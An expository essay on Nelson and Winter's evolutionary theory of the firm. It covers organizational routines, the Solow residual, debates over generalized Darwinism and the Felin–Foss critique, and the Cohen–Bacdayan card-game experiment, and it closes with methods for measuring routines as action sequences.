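# Organizational routines and the evolutionary theory of the firm: what the theory explained, and what it suggests about AI

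## The firm in static theory and the evolutionary alternative

The evolutionary theory of the firm is an economic account of how businesses decide what to do and how industries change as a result. Two American economists, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, developed it in the 1970s and gave it its standard form in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They held that firms run largely on routines, meaning repeated, recognizable patterns of coordinated action that persist when staff change. Firms change their routines by inventing something new or copying others, and in the market, firms with profitable routines grow. With these ideas Nelson and Winter hoped to explain economic growth, the rise of dominant firms, and the large differences between firms that make the same thing. They opposed an older theory of the firm, which economics students still learn first.

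### The textbook firm

In the textbook a firm is a single decision-maker with one aim, profit, and a complete list of the things it could do. Nelson and Winter open their chapter on *Skills* by naming the three ideas involved: objectives, choice sets, and behaviour as the choice of the best item in the set. The choice set usually takes the form of a production function, a formula giving the most output obtainable from given amounts of capital and labour. Write it as Q = F(K, L), where Q is output, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is hours of labour. If the product sells at price p, an hour of labour costs w and the use of a unit of capital costs r, the firm picks K and L so as to make

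pF(K, L) − wL − rK

as large as possible. At the best point one more hour of labour adds exactly w to revenue, and one more unit of capital adds exactly r. If an extra hour brought in more than it cost, the firm would hire it, and if the last hour brought in less, the firm would let it go.

In equilibrium, prices settle where the quantity that firms want to sell equals the quantity that buyers want, and new firms enter until no firm earns more than the normal return on capital. The theory is static in that firms choose the most profitable of a known set of options and markets are at rest.

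The theory quickly answers questions such as what firms will do when wages rise (use fewer hours of labor and more machines). *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016) sharply attacks the mainstream, but credits the theory with a convenient tool kit for working out what self-interest leads to, and with occasionally surprising conclusions. Winter does not much object to the assumption that firms want profit. "The deep problem is with the opportunity sets," he writes. The theory takes the production function as given and treats knowing how to make something as possessing the formula. It does not explain how a firm came by the formula or how the formula changes.

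### The unexplained remainder

Those questions turned out to matter a great deal for economic growth. In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow, in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, treated the whole United States economy as if it had one production function, Q = A(t)F(K, L). The multiplier A(t) stands for anything that raises output without raising the measured inputs. If doubling both inputs doubles output, then

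growth of output per hour = growth of A + s × growth of capital per hour

where s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The share enters through the equilibrium assumption. When firms use capital up to the point where the last unit just earns its cost, capital's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. Statisticians can measure everything in the equation except the growth of A, so Solow got that by subtraction. Suppose capital per hour grows by 1 percent a year and its owners receive a third of income. Capital then accounts for a third of a percentage point of growth in output per hour, and whatever growth there is beyond that goes into A.

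In Solow's figures, output per hour worked rose from 62.3 cents in 1909 to $1.275 in 1949, in constant dollars, while A rose by about 81 percent. Dividing $1.275 by 1.81 gives roughly 70.5 cents, which is what an hour would have yielded in 1949 with the added capital but without the rise in A. More capital per hour therefore accounts for about 8 cents of the 65-cent gain, or one eighth. Economists now call the other seven eighths the Solow residual. Fogel (2011), in *The Impact of the Asian Miracle on the Theory of Economic Growth*, describes the split as 13 and 87 percent of the growth of output, but Solow divided up the growth of output per hour, which excludes growth in the number of hours worked.

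Other economists had found the same thing. As Fogel recounts, researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private institute that built much of America's early national income data, had been dividing output by a weighted index of all measured inputs since the late 1930s. This ratio is called total factor productivity. In 1956 one of these researchers, Moses Abramovitz, published a study that reached back to the 1870s, and he called the residual a "measure of our ignorance". Recalling the study decades later in *Search for the Sources of Growth*, he put the contribution of total factor productivity at 90 percent of the growth of output per head and 80 percent of the growth of output per hour. Pasinetti (1959), in *On Concepts and Measures of Changes in Productivity*, remarked that such figures surprised economists because none of their theories, from David Ricardo's in the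 early nineteenth century onward, had led them to expect them.

The source of the remainder was open to dispute. Abramovitz suspected that much of it came from badly measured inputs, since the index left out schooling, training on the job and spending on research. If he was right, better measurement would shrink the remainder, and the theory of the firm could stay as it was. Solow called the remainder technical change. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* points out that he took its rate as given from outside the model, though he knew it might have economic causes.

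People who studied technology were uncomfortable that the largest source of growth had a label but no explanation, and many of them examined how technical advance happens. According to Nelson (2005), in *Where Are We Now on an Evolutionary Theory of Economic Growth*, their observations did not fit a theory that assumes continuing equilibrium. An inventor does not pick from a list of known options. Different firms try different things at the same time, many attempts fail, and people learn how well a new method works mostly by using it.

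The residual does not by itself refute any part of static theory. Solow calculated it using that theory's own assumptions, and an economist can consistently believe both that A rises and that firms maximize profit at every moment. The case against the textbook firm had to come from studies of invention and of how managers spend their time.

### How Nelson and Winter came to the theory

Nelson and Winter were colleagues in 1959–61 and again in 1966–68 at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded largely by the US Air Force. Nelson had been working on invention and growth. Winter had written his Yale dissertation on Milton Friedman's argument that natural selection among firms justifies assuming that they maximize profits. He had found that the conclusion depended on conditions Friedman never mentioned.

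The link to Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who argued that innovation by entrepreneurs drives capitalism, came about partly by luck. Winter recalls that Burton Klein, the head of RAND's economics department, came into his office in the autumn of 1967 to borrow a copy of Schumpeter's early book *The Theory of Economic Development*. By the end of the conversation Winter had agreed to lecture on Schumpeter to Klein's undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology, and he reread the book to prepare. It begins with an economy that has no innovation, where everyone keeps producing in the same way out of habit. In Schumpeter's view, the methods available to a firm at any date are the ones history has left it, and entrepreneurs change them. Winter saw in this the beginnings of an answer to the question that the production function leaves unanswered. Schumpeter's later *Capitalism,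 Socialism and Democracy* added the theme of competition through innovation and the question of whether large or small firms are better at it.

To describe the inside of the firm, Nelson and Winter drew on the Carnegie School, a group around Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. These researchers went into companies and found that people at the operating level set prices, output and inputs by standard procedures and local bargaining, without working out which alternative would bring the most profit. For example, a shop might price its goods by adding a fixed percentage to cost. Simon called the underlying attitude satisficing, which means keeping the current way of acting while results are good enough and looking for another only when they are not.

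When Winter reviewed Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) for the *American Economic Review*, he noticed that it described firms closely but offered little on whole markets. His own models covered whole markets, but he had chosen their firms' behaviour mainly to make the mathematics easy. The obvious step was to put realistic firms into the evolving market. He and Nelson left RAND for different universities in 1968, and from 1969 they tried to turn Winter's paper on Schumpeter into an article. They never managed to, but their book appeared in 1982. Nelson has described it as a marriage of an evolutionary theory of technology with a behavioural theory of the firm, in which firms compete as Schumpeter described.

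### Routines, search and market selection

A made-up industry illustrates the theory's three parts. Three bakeries, Ames, Burke and Cole, sell the same loaf in the same town for $2.00, and each bakes 1,000 loaves a day. They have different routines, or ways of running the night shift. A loaf costs $1.80 to make with Ames's routine, $2.00 with Burke's and $2.20 with Cole's. Nobody at Cole chose the costly routine from a list; the bakery has always worked this way, and new bakers learn it from the old ones.

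In market selection, firms with more profitable routines grow and the rest shrink or exit. Suppose a bakery's output grows by 10 percent a year for every 20 cents of profit on a loaf and shrinks by 10 percent a year for every 20 cents of loss, while the price stays the same. Ames then expands, Burke stays the same size and Cole contracts. The average cost of a loaf in the town falls from $2.00 to about $1.94 after five years and $1.89 after ten, although no bakery has changed how it bakes.

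Search is a firm's attempt to change its routines by innovating or by imitating other firms. Burke breaks even and is content with that, so it does not search. Cole is losing money, so after a year it sends someone to learn Ames's routines. The copy is imperfect because Ames's bakers could not write down some of what they know, and Cole's cost falls only to $1.90. Even so, the town's average cost drops at once to about $1.90, which selection alone would have taken nearly nine years to achieve.

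The comparison depends on the numbers chosen, but it shows that selection and imitation, two very different processes, can produce the same improvement in the average. Nelson (2017), in *Economics from an Evolutionary Perspective*, reports that in most empirical studies a better practice spreads mainly because more firms adopt it, and less because its first users grow. Search also need not be blind. Looking back in 2005, Nelson thought that he and Winter had paid too little attention to conscious problem-solving and to the science that searchers can use to identify likely dead ends.

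In static theory, the three bakeries could not keep operating at different costs. All three would know Ames's method and use it, and competition would push the price down towards $1.80. To explain the different costs, an economist using this theory would look for a hidden difference in the inputs, such as a better oven or cheaper flour.

### What would count as success

Winter complains that mainstream economists support their theory with findings that have "zero power to discriminate" between it and its competitors. His example is the economist who invites a doubter to walk down the street and look for hundred-dollar bills on the pavement. There are none, as the theory of maximizing choice implies. But an evolutionary economist also expects none, since picking up money takes almost no calculation.

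The complaint applies equally to the evolutionary theory. Nelson proposes to judge a broad theoretical perspective by how much the research it inspires helps people understand the economy and questions of policy. That standard is reasonable but incomplete, because a perspective can inspire excellent research whose results would have been the same without it. Under a stricter standard, a result would count in favor of the theory only if it predicts or explains something that the rival theory does not, depends on routines or market selection, and has survived a test it could have failed. A simulation that its builders adjusted until it matched the record has not yet faced such a test. Any theory in which firms can copy each other would predict that costs in the town fell after Cole copied Ames, so that result gives the evolutionary theory very little support.

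The case for evolutionary theory depends on which rival it is compared with, and static theory is fairly easy to beat. Nelson points out that firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity and profit, which evolutionary economists expect and neoclassical economists (his term for the mainstream) have trouble explaining. He is right about the textbook firm, but mainstream economists have since built models in which differing firms enter, grow and exit while each still optimizes, with expectations consistent with how the industry really works. Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes's *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (1995) is a well-known example. In these models, which can be called dynamic equilibrium theory, firms invest in improvement with uncertain results, and they come to differ through luck. The theory can therefore explain three bakeries with three different costs. Even staying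 open at a loss may be sensible for Cole, if closing would mean giving up a fair chance of doing better later.

Evidence against this second rival has to show how firms decide. Suppose Ames's method became public knowledge and cost almost nothing to adopt. If Burke optimizes, it would adopt the method as soon as the expected gain exceeded the cost, regardless of last year's results, whereas if it satisfices, it would leave the method alone until business turned bad. Finding that many firms wait for bad business before adopting such methods would count against both rivals, provided that the bad business had not itself changed the method's cost or value.

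## What a routine is and in what sense it is inherited

If Burke keeps its way of baking until business turns bad, something must hold it in place. Nelson and Winter begin their explanation with individual people. In *Skills*, they define a skill as the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of coordinated actions that usually achieves its aim in its usual setting. Serving a tennis ball and judging which applicant to hire are both skills. Each step triggers the next, and the performer makes many small choices without noticing them. A good typist can type "through" as one unit but has to slow down to type the same letters in reverse.

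Much of the knowledge in a skill is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully write it down. Nelson and Winter took the idea from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose example was swimming. Swimmers stay afloat partly by keeping more air than usual in their lungs, and most do not know they do it. Tacitness comes in degrees. People can explain algebra in words more fully than carpentry, and carpentry more fully than gymnastics. They can put a surprising amount into words when enough is at stake. In emergencies, radio instructions have enabled people who could not fly to land a small plane.

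A routine is to an organization roughly what a skill is to a person. On a building site, a worker signals "down a little more" and the crane operator lowers the hook. This works only if the operator understands the signal. Everyone on the site knows their own job, including which signals call for which action, and nobody has to know the whole operation. Often the work itself is the signal, as when a half-finished car arrives at the next station on an assembly line. Nelson and Winter conclude that organizations "remember by doing". Files and manuals help, but most of the knowledge is held by the staff, and each person's knowledge is useful only in combination with what their colleagues know. (The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss later complained that this account neglects the individuals.) The drawback of remembering by doing is that skills deteriorate without practice, so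 a response that people practise for a few days every other year will be slow and unreliable when the firm needs it.

People must also be willing to do their part. Official hours may run from nine to five, but everyone accepts that little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Nelson and Winter call this a truce between people with different interests. Supervisors get the usual amount of work, staff put up with the usual amount of checking, and executives leave each other's territory alone. Because the terms are mostly unwritten, a sensible proposal can look like an attack. Burke's bakers might know that Ames's method is cheaper and still avoid it, because adopting it would reopen the question of who works nights.

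An economist could call even this optimal by arguing that the cheaper method was never really available to Burke because it would start a quarrel. Nelson and Winter reply that this argument is irrefutable only if what the firm did is the only evidence of what it could have done. Evidence from inside the firm, or from rivals that made the change, can show that it had other options.

### Neighbouring terms and hard cases

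Nelson and Winter used "routine" for anything from one worker's skill to the activity of a whole company, so later writers had to distinguish it from related concepts. Hodgson (2004), in *The Concept of a Routine*, reports a consensus that individuals have habits and groups have routines. For example, a baker at Ames who always adds the salt last has a habit, while the night shift has a routine built from many such habits, in which one baker's finished dough prompts the next to start shaping.

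A card on a bakery wall that lists the steps is what Winter calls a nominal routine, a description of how to do the work. The true routine is what the bakers repeatedly do, which may differ from the card. A decision rule links information to a choice, for instance "charge 20 percent more than cost", and it belongs to a routine only if the firm keeps acting on it. Hodgson uses this pricing rule to show that the regularity lies in the routine rather than in the prices, which will fluctuate if costs do.

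A capability is what the organization can reliably achieve, such as a thousand good loaves by six in the morning. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, 2005) describes routines as the place where capabilities reside, but organizations can have the same capability and different routines, as the three bakeries do. Technology is the equipment and the physical method, which an engineer can describe without mentioning who does what, but its boundary with routines is blurred. Nelson and Winter thought that skill, organization and technology were so entangled in a working routine that nobody could say exactly where one ended, and they counted the use of the oxygen process for making steel as a routine.

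Hodgson also objects that Nelson and Winter use "routine" sometimes for behaviour and sometimes for the capacity to produce it. When a firm closes for the night, the behaviour stops but the routines remain. He therefore defines a routine as an organized group's stored capacity to respond to cues with a certain sequence of actions. He is right that the capacity lasts overnight, and a new plant has to acquire that same capacity. One can still call a routine a repeated pattern of action if the pattern includes actions that people are ready to repeat.

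With that proviso, the definition helps classify some awkward cases. A manual that nobody uses is only a nominal routine. An evacuation drill is a true routine even if there has never been a fire, because practice maintains the capacity, though Nelson and Winter note that a drill costs money and is poorer practice than a real evacuation. Winter points out that managers deliberately plan and introduce many routines, and that frequent repetition still makes the actions automatic.

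One-off projects fit the concept less well. If Ames builds a second bakehouse and never builds another, it may use its routines for ordering and paying, but the project as a whole is not a routine. Nelson and Winter admit that research laboratories and consulting firms, whose main business is producing change, do not fit their framework neatly. This is a serious gap in a theory of economic change, since such organizations do much of the searching.

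A rule for changing rules can also be a routine. Suppose Cole looks for a new method after losing money for a year. This is a routine for search if Cole has done it several times and would do it again under a new manager, but not if Cole did it once in a panic. Without a requirement of repetition, an economist could describe any change after the fact as the product of a higher routine, and the claim that firms follow routines would be consistent with anything a firm did.

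### Three claims in the gene analogy

Nelson and Winter repeatedly compared routines to genes. The comparison amounts to claiming that routines persist, that organizations pass them on, and that competition can select among them.

Routines persist because people are out of practice at the alternatives, because change could upset fragile truces, and because managers work to keep things running as before. Hodgson retells a story from the historian Elting Morison about an expert who studied film of motorized artillery crews in the Second World War and could not explain why they paused for three seconds before firing. An old soldier recognized the pause as the time once needed to hold the horses. A single anecdote cannot show how common such survivals are, and Nelson and Winter also describe how routines change. When someone with unique knowledge leaves, the successor has to piece the job together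 from whatever clues remain and from colleagues, who may use the opportunity to reshape it in their own favour. Nelson and Winter say that the routine then mutates.

Hodgson concedes that routines are much less durable than genes. Market selection depends on how long routines last compared with how fast the market moves. If bakeries in the bakery town changed their methods every few months, selection would have little time to make any method more common, because even Ames grew by only 10 percent a year.

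The claim that organizations pass routines on is easiest to defend when a firm opens a second plant, using the old one as a template. Each new worker learns one role from the person who holds it, or an experienced worker moves to the new plant after training a successor. Because the roles already fitted together in the old plant, they should fit together in the new one, even if no one understands the whole. A few experienced people can save the new plant a great deal of learning, while the old plant loses little.

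Even so, the copy may fail. In Hungary, Polanyi saw a new machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. Some workers are poor teachers, and others don't want to reveal how easy their jobs are. The truce may be hardest to copy, since a personnel department can hardly recruit people who will get along, or fail to, in just the same way as the original group. In their formal models, Nelson and Winter assume perfect copying within the firm and leave out its cost, but they say they are not deeply committed to this assumption.

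A rival cannot walk round the plant and compare it with its own. It may take the product apart or hire away key staff, but it has to work out the rest for itself. Nelson and Winter joke that an imitator with very few clues might as well claim the more prestigious title of innovator. This limits the analogy with inheritance. For Hodgson, copying counts as replication when the original helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles it, and information passes from one to the other. A firm's second plant can meet all three conditions. A competitor that hears only that a cheaper method exists, and then invents its own, may be encouraged by the news but receives hardly any of the routine. In a 1990 passage that Hodgson quotes, Winter wrote that the question of what firms inherit and how was central and "far from definitive resolution".

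Market selection acts on firms, each of which has many routines. A bakery with an excellent night shift may therefore close because its lease is too expensive, and a wasteful method may spread because the firm using it has the best site in town. Even when it succeeds, Ames may choose not to expand, whereas a firm whose revenue does not cover its costs must eventually change. It may shrink, perhaps when it cannot afford to replace a large machine, or it may drop the routine and survive with another. Competition can thus eliminate a routine without eliminating the firm, whereas an animal cannot exchange its genes when food runs short.

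These points weaken the link between a routine's merit and its spread but don't eliminate it. Evidence should determine how strong the link is, so the definition of a routine should not assume it. Hodgson quotes with approval a definition from Michael Cohen and colleagues (1996), which describes a routine as a capability that an organization has learned "in response to selective pressures". Under that definition, a useless procedure that had never faced selective pressure would not be a routine, and the claim that selection acts on routines would be true partly by definition.

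### Directed search, learning and generations

Genetic mutations arise without regard to what would help the organism, but firms look for improvements where they expect to find them. Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, accepts that in some economic models new variants are therefore already biased towards what suits the circumstances. Selection explains less the more accurately firms search, as Cole did when it went straight to the cheapest bakery in town.

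Firms also pass on what they have learned. If Burke improves its method in March, a plant it opens in June can start with the improved method. Nelson calls theories that allow this Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Standard biological theory rejects this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* describes a continuing controversy over possible cases, including learned behaviour and epigenetic inheritance (roughly, the inheritance of changes in how genes work rather than in the genes themselves). The label fits firms awkwardly. If the routine is the gene, Burke has altered the gene itself, which makes the change a deliberate mutation. The change is Lamarckian only if the gene is something underlying the routine, such as the bakers' habits, and the method is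 a trait those habits produce.

Firms also lack clear generations. Biologists can measure how a gene's frequency changes from parents to offspring, but a firm can grow for a century without offspring and replace every routine it began with. Economists can instead measure each routine's share of output from year to year, but they then have to separate growth by firms that already used the routine from adoption by firms that did not.

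### The dispute over generalized Darwinism

Geoffrey Hodgson and the economist Thorbjørn Knudsen think Darwin's core principles still apply despite these differences. Their generalized Darwinism holds that variation, inheritance and selection operate in any population of varied entities that compete to survive and can pass on what they know, whatever the mechanism. Deliberate choice does not rule this out, since pigeon breeders also select deliberately. Hodgson and Knudsen adopt the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which are copied, and interactors, which are cohesive wholes whose interactions with their environment cause some replicators to spread more than others. They argue that routines are replicators and firms are interactors.

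Hodgson and Knudsen use the framework to identify the questions an economist needs to answer: what varies, what is copied and how, and what competition acts on. This has had some success, since it revealed the ambiguity in Nelson and Winter's use of "routine" and how little detail they gave about inheritance. The choice of the firm as interactor is less secure. An interactor's parts should depend on the survival of the whole, but a large corporation can sell a working plant, with its routines, to another. Nelson and Winter themselves suggest that in a company with many sites, organizational memory may exist mainly in the individual plants. In such a company, the plant may be the better choice of interactor.

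Nelson draws a looser analogy with biology. He calls a theory evolutionary if it explains how something changes over time through partly random variation, a process that systematically weeds out variants, and enough inertia to preserve what survives. The definition doesn't require replicators or even a population. Building a house fits it if the builder revises a tentative plan as the house goes up, but not if the builder follows a fixed blueprint. Nelson also excludes models in which firms grow purely by chance. In his view, people often innovate and choose between methods deliberately and knowledgeably, and a firm's survival is only occasionally at stake. He finds the analogy useful because it draws attention to processes that equilibrium models leave out. But his definition also covers a single person learning chess, so we learn little about markets from the label alone.

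The German economist Ulrich Witt objects to taking Darwin's principles as the starting point. He argues that biological evolution produced human beings who can learn and invent, and that economic change has since followed its own rules at a much faster pace. People drop projects that they expect to fail, and firms that are falling behind competitors respond by inventing, so variation and selection are not the separate processes that the Darwinian scheme suggests. Witt would begin with how new ideas arise and spread, and he thinks the analogy with biology mainly risks directing attention to the wrong questions.

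Jack Vromen, a Dutch philosopher of economics, argues that principles broad enough to cover both finches and firms explain very little about either, so the explanation has to come from the details. He also thinks the comparison with genes misleads when it suggests that routines program behaviour, because people carrying out a routine can still deliberate and choose. Hodgson and Knudsen agree that the general principles need detailed theories to fill them in, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the principles help anyone find those theories. Nelson and Winter's models do not depend on the answer. They assume that firms keep their routines for a while, that profitable firms expand, and that search turns up something new, and an economist can check each assumption without deciding what in a firm corresponds to a gene.

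## Whether routines can be defined and measured

To check whether firms keep their routines, an economist must be able to recognize a routine and tell when it has changed. In *Organizational Routines*, Felin and Foss (2004) doubted that anyone could do this. They wrote that after two decades of research there was no theory of where routines come from, no agreed definition, no way to measure them and no clear account of how they give a firm an advantage. They published the argument as a journal article in 2005, and Foss (2006) recalled in *Structure and Agency* that it caused "quite a stir".

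### Explaining firms through their people

Felin and Foss start from methodological individualism, the principle that social scientists should explain what a group does by what its members want, know and do, and by how they affect one another. They hold a mild form of it, in which an organization's structures may influence its people but an explanation may not begin with those structures. By this standard they approve of the Carnegie School, whose "standard operating procedures" were explicit rules that somebody had written. Nelson and Winter's routines, by contrast, are collective, partly tacit and hard to observe. Felin and Foss complain that the 1982 book connects individuals to organizations only through an analogy between skills and routines.

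Winter replies that he and Nelson did give routines a foundation in individuals, though not the kind economists look for. Mainstream theory starts from people who are good at calculating, whereas Nelson and Winter started from people who are good at what they have practised. A baker's habit works the same way whether the cue is an oven timer or a colleague's finished dough, so routines need no special theory of human nature. Winter compares the skills of an organization's members to the pieces of a giant Lego set. This answers the charge that routines have no basis in individuals, but it leaves open how those skills are first combined into a routine, which Winter concedes is much harder to explain than how an existing routine persists.

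Brian Pentland and Martha Feldman, two American organization theorists, treat actions as the basic units of a routine and explain the routine by how one action comes to follow another. Their approach suits measurement because actions often leave records, but Felin and Foss could still ask who takes those actions and why.

Another criticism is that researchers who credit a firm's success to its routines implicitly treat its staff as interchangeable. But people choose their employers. A promising scientist joins the best laboratory that will hire her, so the laboratory's results may owe more to who joined than to how it works. Felin and Foss compare this to education, where early sociologists attributed differences in learning to schools and later ones attributed most of them to the pupils. They also doubt that organizations can lose many people without harm, and cite research suggesting that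 firms can acquire a capability by hiring a few key individuals.

Self-selection is a serious problem for any study that compares firms and calls the unexplained difference a routine, but it does not show that routines add nothing. Hodgson argues that colleagues' habits trigger one another, so a team can have abilities that its members lack separately, and a recruit acquires the habits that colleagues' cues call for. Felin and Foss themselves accept that similar people can settle into different conventions when a situation has several stable outcomes. Two groups may then differ even though their members are alike. How much of the difference between real firms arises in this way remains in dispute.

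Peter Klein, an economist who shared a blog with Foss, asked how anyone could test the value of routines. In a comment on *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (Foss 2006), he noted that one could test the value of a brand by replacing the entire workforce and keeping the name. The same test fails for routines, because they would leave with the workers.

Replacing workers gradually would be more informative. Suppose Ames, the cheapest of the three bakeries, replaces all its bakers with people of ordinary ability. If its low cost depended on the old bakers' talents, the cost should rise whether they leave together or one at a time. If newcomers learn the routine from colleagues, the cost should stay low when bakers are replaced one at a time and rise when everyone leaves at once. Ames could also keep all its bakers and shuffle them between shifts. Any loss of speed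 would then come from separating bakers who had worked together. Another commenter gave the example of McDonald's, which keeps its quality consistent despite high staff turnover. That fits the idea of a routine, but detailed manuals and purpose-built kitchens could have the same effect.

### Origins and explanatory power

Felin and Foss also object that the theory takes routines as given. They argue that tracing a routine to earlier experience doesn't explain how it began. They would start the explanation with who founded the firm, whom it attracted and who left. They quote Winter's earlier admission that the origin of routines "deserves vastly more attention".

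*Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, a later simulation study on which Pentland worked, models workers who remember facts, how to do things and who knows what. Routines form as networks of these workers repeat sequences of tasks, and the model also tracks what happens to the routines when downsizing removes staff. The simulation shows that individual memories could be enough to produce routines, but not that routines in firms form that way.

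Felin and Foss conclude that routines explain little if they have no known origin and no clear definition. A researcher picks a successful company, finds something distinctive about how it works, and calls that the capability behind its success. Writers have included strategies, incentives and memory in the concept of a routine, so that it covers nearly everything about an organization, even though managers spend much of their day on exceptions to routine.

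The concept's supporters shared some of these worries. *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations* (Cohen, Burkhart et al., 1996) reports on a four-day workshop in 1995 where seven researchers, including Winter, tried to settle what a routine is. Some wanted to reserve the word for actions people perform without deliberating. Others would include deliberate choices that people make in the same way each time. Psychologists have a standard test for the narrower definition. People carry out the routine while doing something else that demands attention, and if the routine is automatic, their performance of it should suffer little. One participant objected that the narrower definition would leave economists too little to study.

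A theory of market selection can use the wider definition, which includes deliberate behaviour, because markets favour a profitable pricing rule whether or not anyone thinks before applying it. To explain why firms are slow to change, researchers need to know whether the behaviour is automatic. Under either definition, they can answer the criticism that they are telling stories by specifying the routine in advance and predicting how the firm will respond to something new.

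Foss has a separate argument that would make the definition less important. He says an evolutionary theory of the firm needs only that firms adjust slowly enough for some to outgrow others before the laggards catch up. Political deadlock or managers' biases could slow a firm's adjustment just as well as "semi-mystical entities, called 'routines'". He is right about the arithmetic of market selection. In the bakery town, Ames gains share as long as the cost differences last, whether routines or something else preserves them.

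But slow adjustment does not explain what a firm copies when it opens a second plant, or why a rival copies it imperfectly. What would end the slowness also depends on its cause. A new chief executive might break a deadlock in a week, while bakers used to one method would still need months to learn another. The deadlock may also be part of the routine, since Nelson and Winter used the idea of a truce to explain how conflict holds a way of working in place.

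### The card-game experiment

The best-known evidence that routines rest on individual habits comes from an experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan at the University of Michigan. Pairs of people played a cooperative card game on computers. Egidi (1994) reproduces the rules in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*. The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Each player holds one card, and of the other four, two lie face up and two face down. One of the face-up cards is in a place called the target, and the pair must put the red two there.

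At each turn a player either passes or swaps the card in hand for one on the board. One player, the Colorkeeper, may swap with the target only if the new card has the same colour as the one it replaces. The other, the Numberkeeper, may do so only if the new card has the same number. Neither player can see the other's card.

In one deal, the Colorkeeper holds the red two and moves first. The target is the black three, the other face-up card is the black two, and the Numberkeeper holds the black four. The Colorkeeper cannot play the red two on to the target, because the colour would change. But the pair can finish in four moves:

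1. The Colorkeeper swaps the red two for the black two, which leaves the red two face up.
2. The Numberkeeper picks up the red two in exchange for the black four.
3. The Colorkeeper swaps the black two for the black three on the target.
4. The Numberkeeper swaps the red two for the black two on the target.

Cohen and Bacdayan reported in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994) that, with practice, the pairs in their experiment developed interlocking patterns of play that had the chief characteristics of organizational routines. In *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* (2012), Cohen listed these characteristics as fast action, slow forgetting and a tendency to start a familiar pattern in the wrong circumstances. Experienced players got their next card ready while they waited for the move they knew their partner would make. When the experimenters changed the specification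 of the game, the pairs were slow to adapt, according to Felin and Foss.

These are also the properties of procedural memory, which stores habits and skills, including their tacit part. Psychologists distinguish it from declarative memory, which stores facts and events, partly because some brain-injured patients have lost certain abilities but kept others. Cohen and Bacdayan inferred that each player stored their own part of the routine in procedural memory. The inference is indirect because they observed only how people played.

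Winter also argues against optimizing theories. The speed that pairs gained through practice depended on how the experimenters presented the problem, not on its underlying logic. A rational player would make the same choices in any two versions of a game that differ only in their labels. An economist could answer that reusing an old pattern saves the effort of thinking. This would explain some of the sluggishness, but only by giving the textbook decision-maker the limits on calculation that the Carnegie School had insisted on.

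Felin and Foss reply that the implications of a card game for firms are unclear. The game does lack bosses, departments and customers. Its players also had no conflicting interests, and so needed no truce, because the researchers paid each pair jointly and paid more for finishing sooner. But the experiment let researchers observe a group pattern arising from the learning of two individuals, the kind of case Felin and Foss had found missing.

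Egidi repeated the experiment in Italy with 32 pairs, who each played the same 40 deals. There were too many possible deals for anyone to memorize a sequence of moves for each, and he argues that players instead remembered a few simple if-then rules. The condition could be a layout of the cards or something the partner did. A Numberkeeper, for example, might pick up the red two whenever it appeared. The pair's joint sequence of moves came from two private sets of rules, and neither player had to know the whole sequence. Players also tried only some of the possible rules, so a pair could settle on a workable pattern and never discover a better one.

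Working together may even make a bad routine harder to drop. Bornstein, a psychologist at the University of Basel, reports an experiment in which people first learned a procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves discs between pegs. They then worked alone or in pairs on new versions in which the old procedure led to a long detour. Pairs stuck to the procedure more stubbornly than individuals did, even though either member might have noticed the detour. The result counts against the view that a group's routine is merely the sum of its members' habits.

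### Comparing sequences of actions

Cohen and Bacdayan's computers recorded every move, so the game is a convenient example of how researchers measure a routine. The researchers first assign each action a code. U is a swap with the face-up card beside the target, D is a swap with a face-down card, T is a swap with the target, and P is a pass. The four moves described above become UUTT. The same deal has another solution if the Numberkeeper finds the red three among the face-down cards. The Colorkeeper passes, the Numberkeeper draws the red three, the Colorkeeper passes again, the Numberkeeper swaps the red three for the black three on the target, and the Colorkeeper swaps in the red two. This sequence is coded PDPTT.

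The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Here it is three:

UUTT → PUTT → PDTT → PDPTT

The first two edits are substitutions and the third inserts a pass. Dividing the 3 edits by the length of the longer sequence, 5, gives 0.6 on a scale from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for sequences with nothing in common.

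The distance depends on how the researcher codes the actions. If the researcher treats U and D as the same action, fetching a card, and codes both as F, the sequences become FFTT and PFPTT, and the distance falls to two. Ignoring passes as well reduces it to one. None of these choices is wrong, but a study of how players gather information should keep U and D apart, while a study of how they share out the work might not need to.

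In an office, the coder must also decide whether to record behaviour or intention. Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues give the example of faxing a press release to a colleague whom the news affects. The fax is a courtesy if it is sent just before the public announcement but not if it is sent just after, though the behaviour is identical. Different behaviour can also serve the same intention, as when someone warns the colleague in time by phone one month and by fax the next.

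To compare two sites, a researcher can collect many sequences from each and calculate the distances between sequences within each site and across the two. If two bakeries, Ames and Burke, have different routines for the same task, a night at Ames should usually resemble another night at Ames more than a night at Burke. One sequence from each bakery would not be enough, because every site varies from day to day and a difference between the two sequences might only reflect an unusual night.

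Collecting sequences of steps by watching people is slow. Many organizations now have event logs, in which software records each step in handling an invoice or a patient, with the time and a case number. Process-mining programs use these logs to work out the order of steps and how often each order occurs. They can cover thousands of cases with little effort, but only the steps recorded in the software. If a nurse does five things and enters them all at the end of the shift, the record will be misleading. And if the software doesn't accept step three before step two, a regular sequence may reflect the software's rules more than people's habits.

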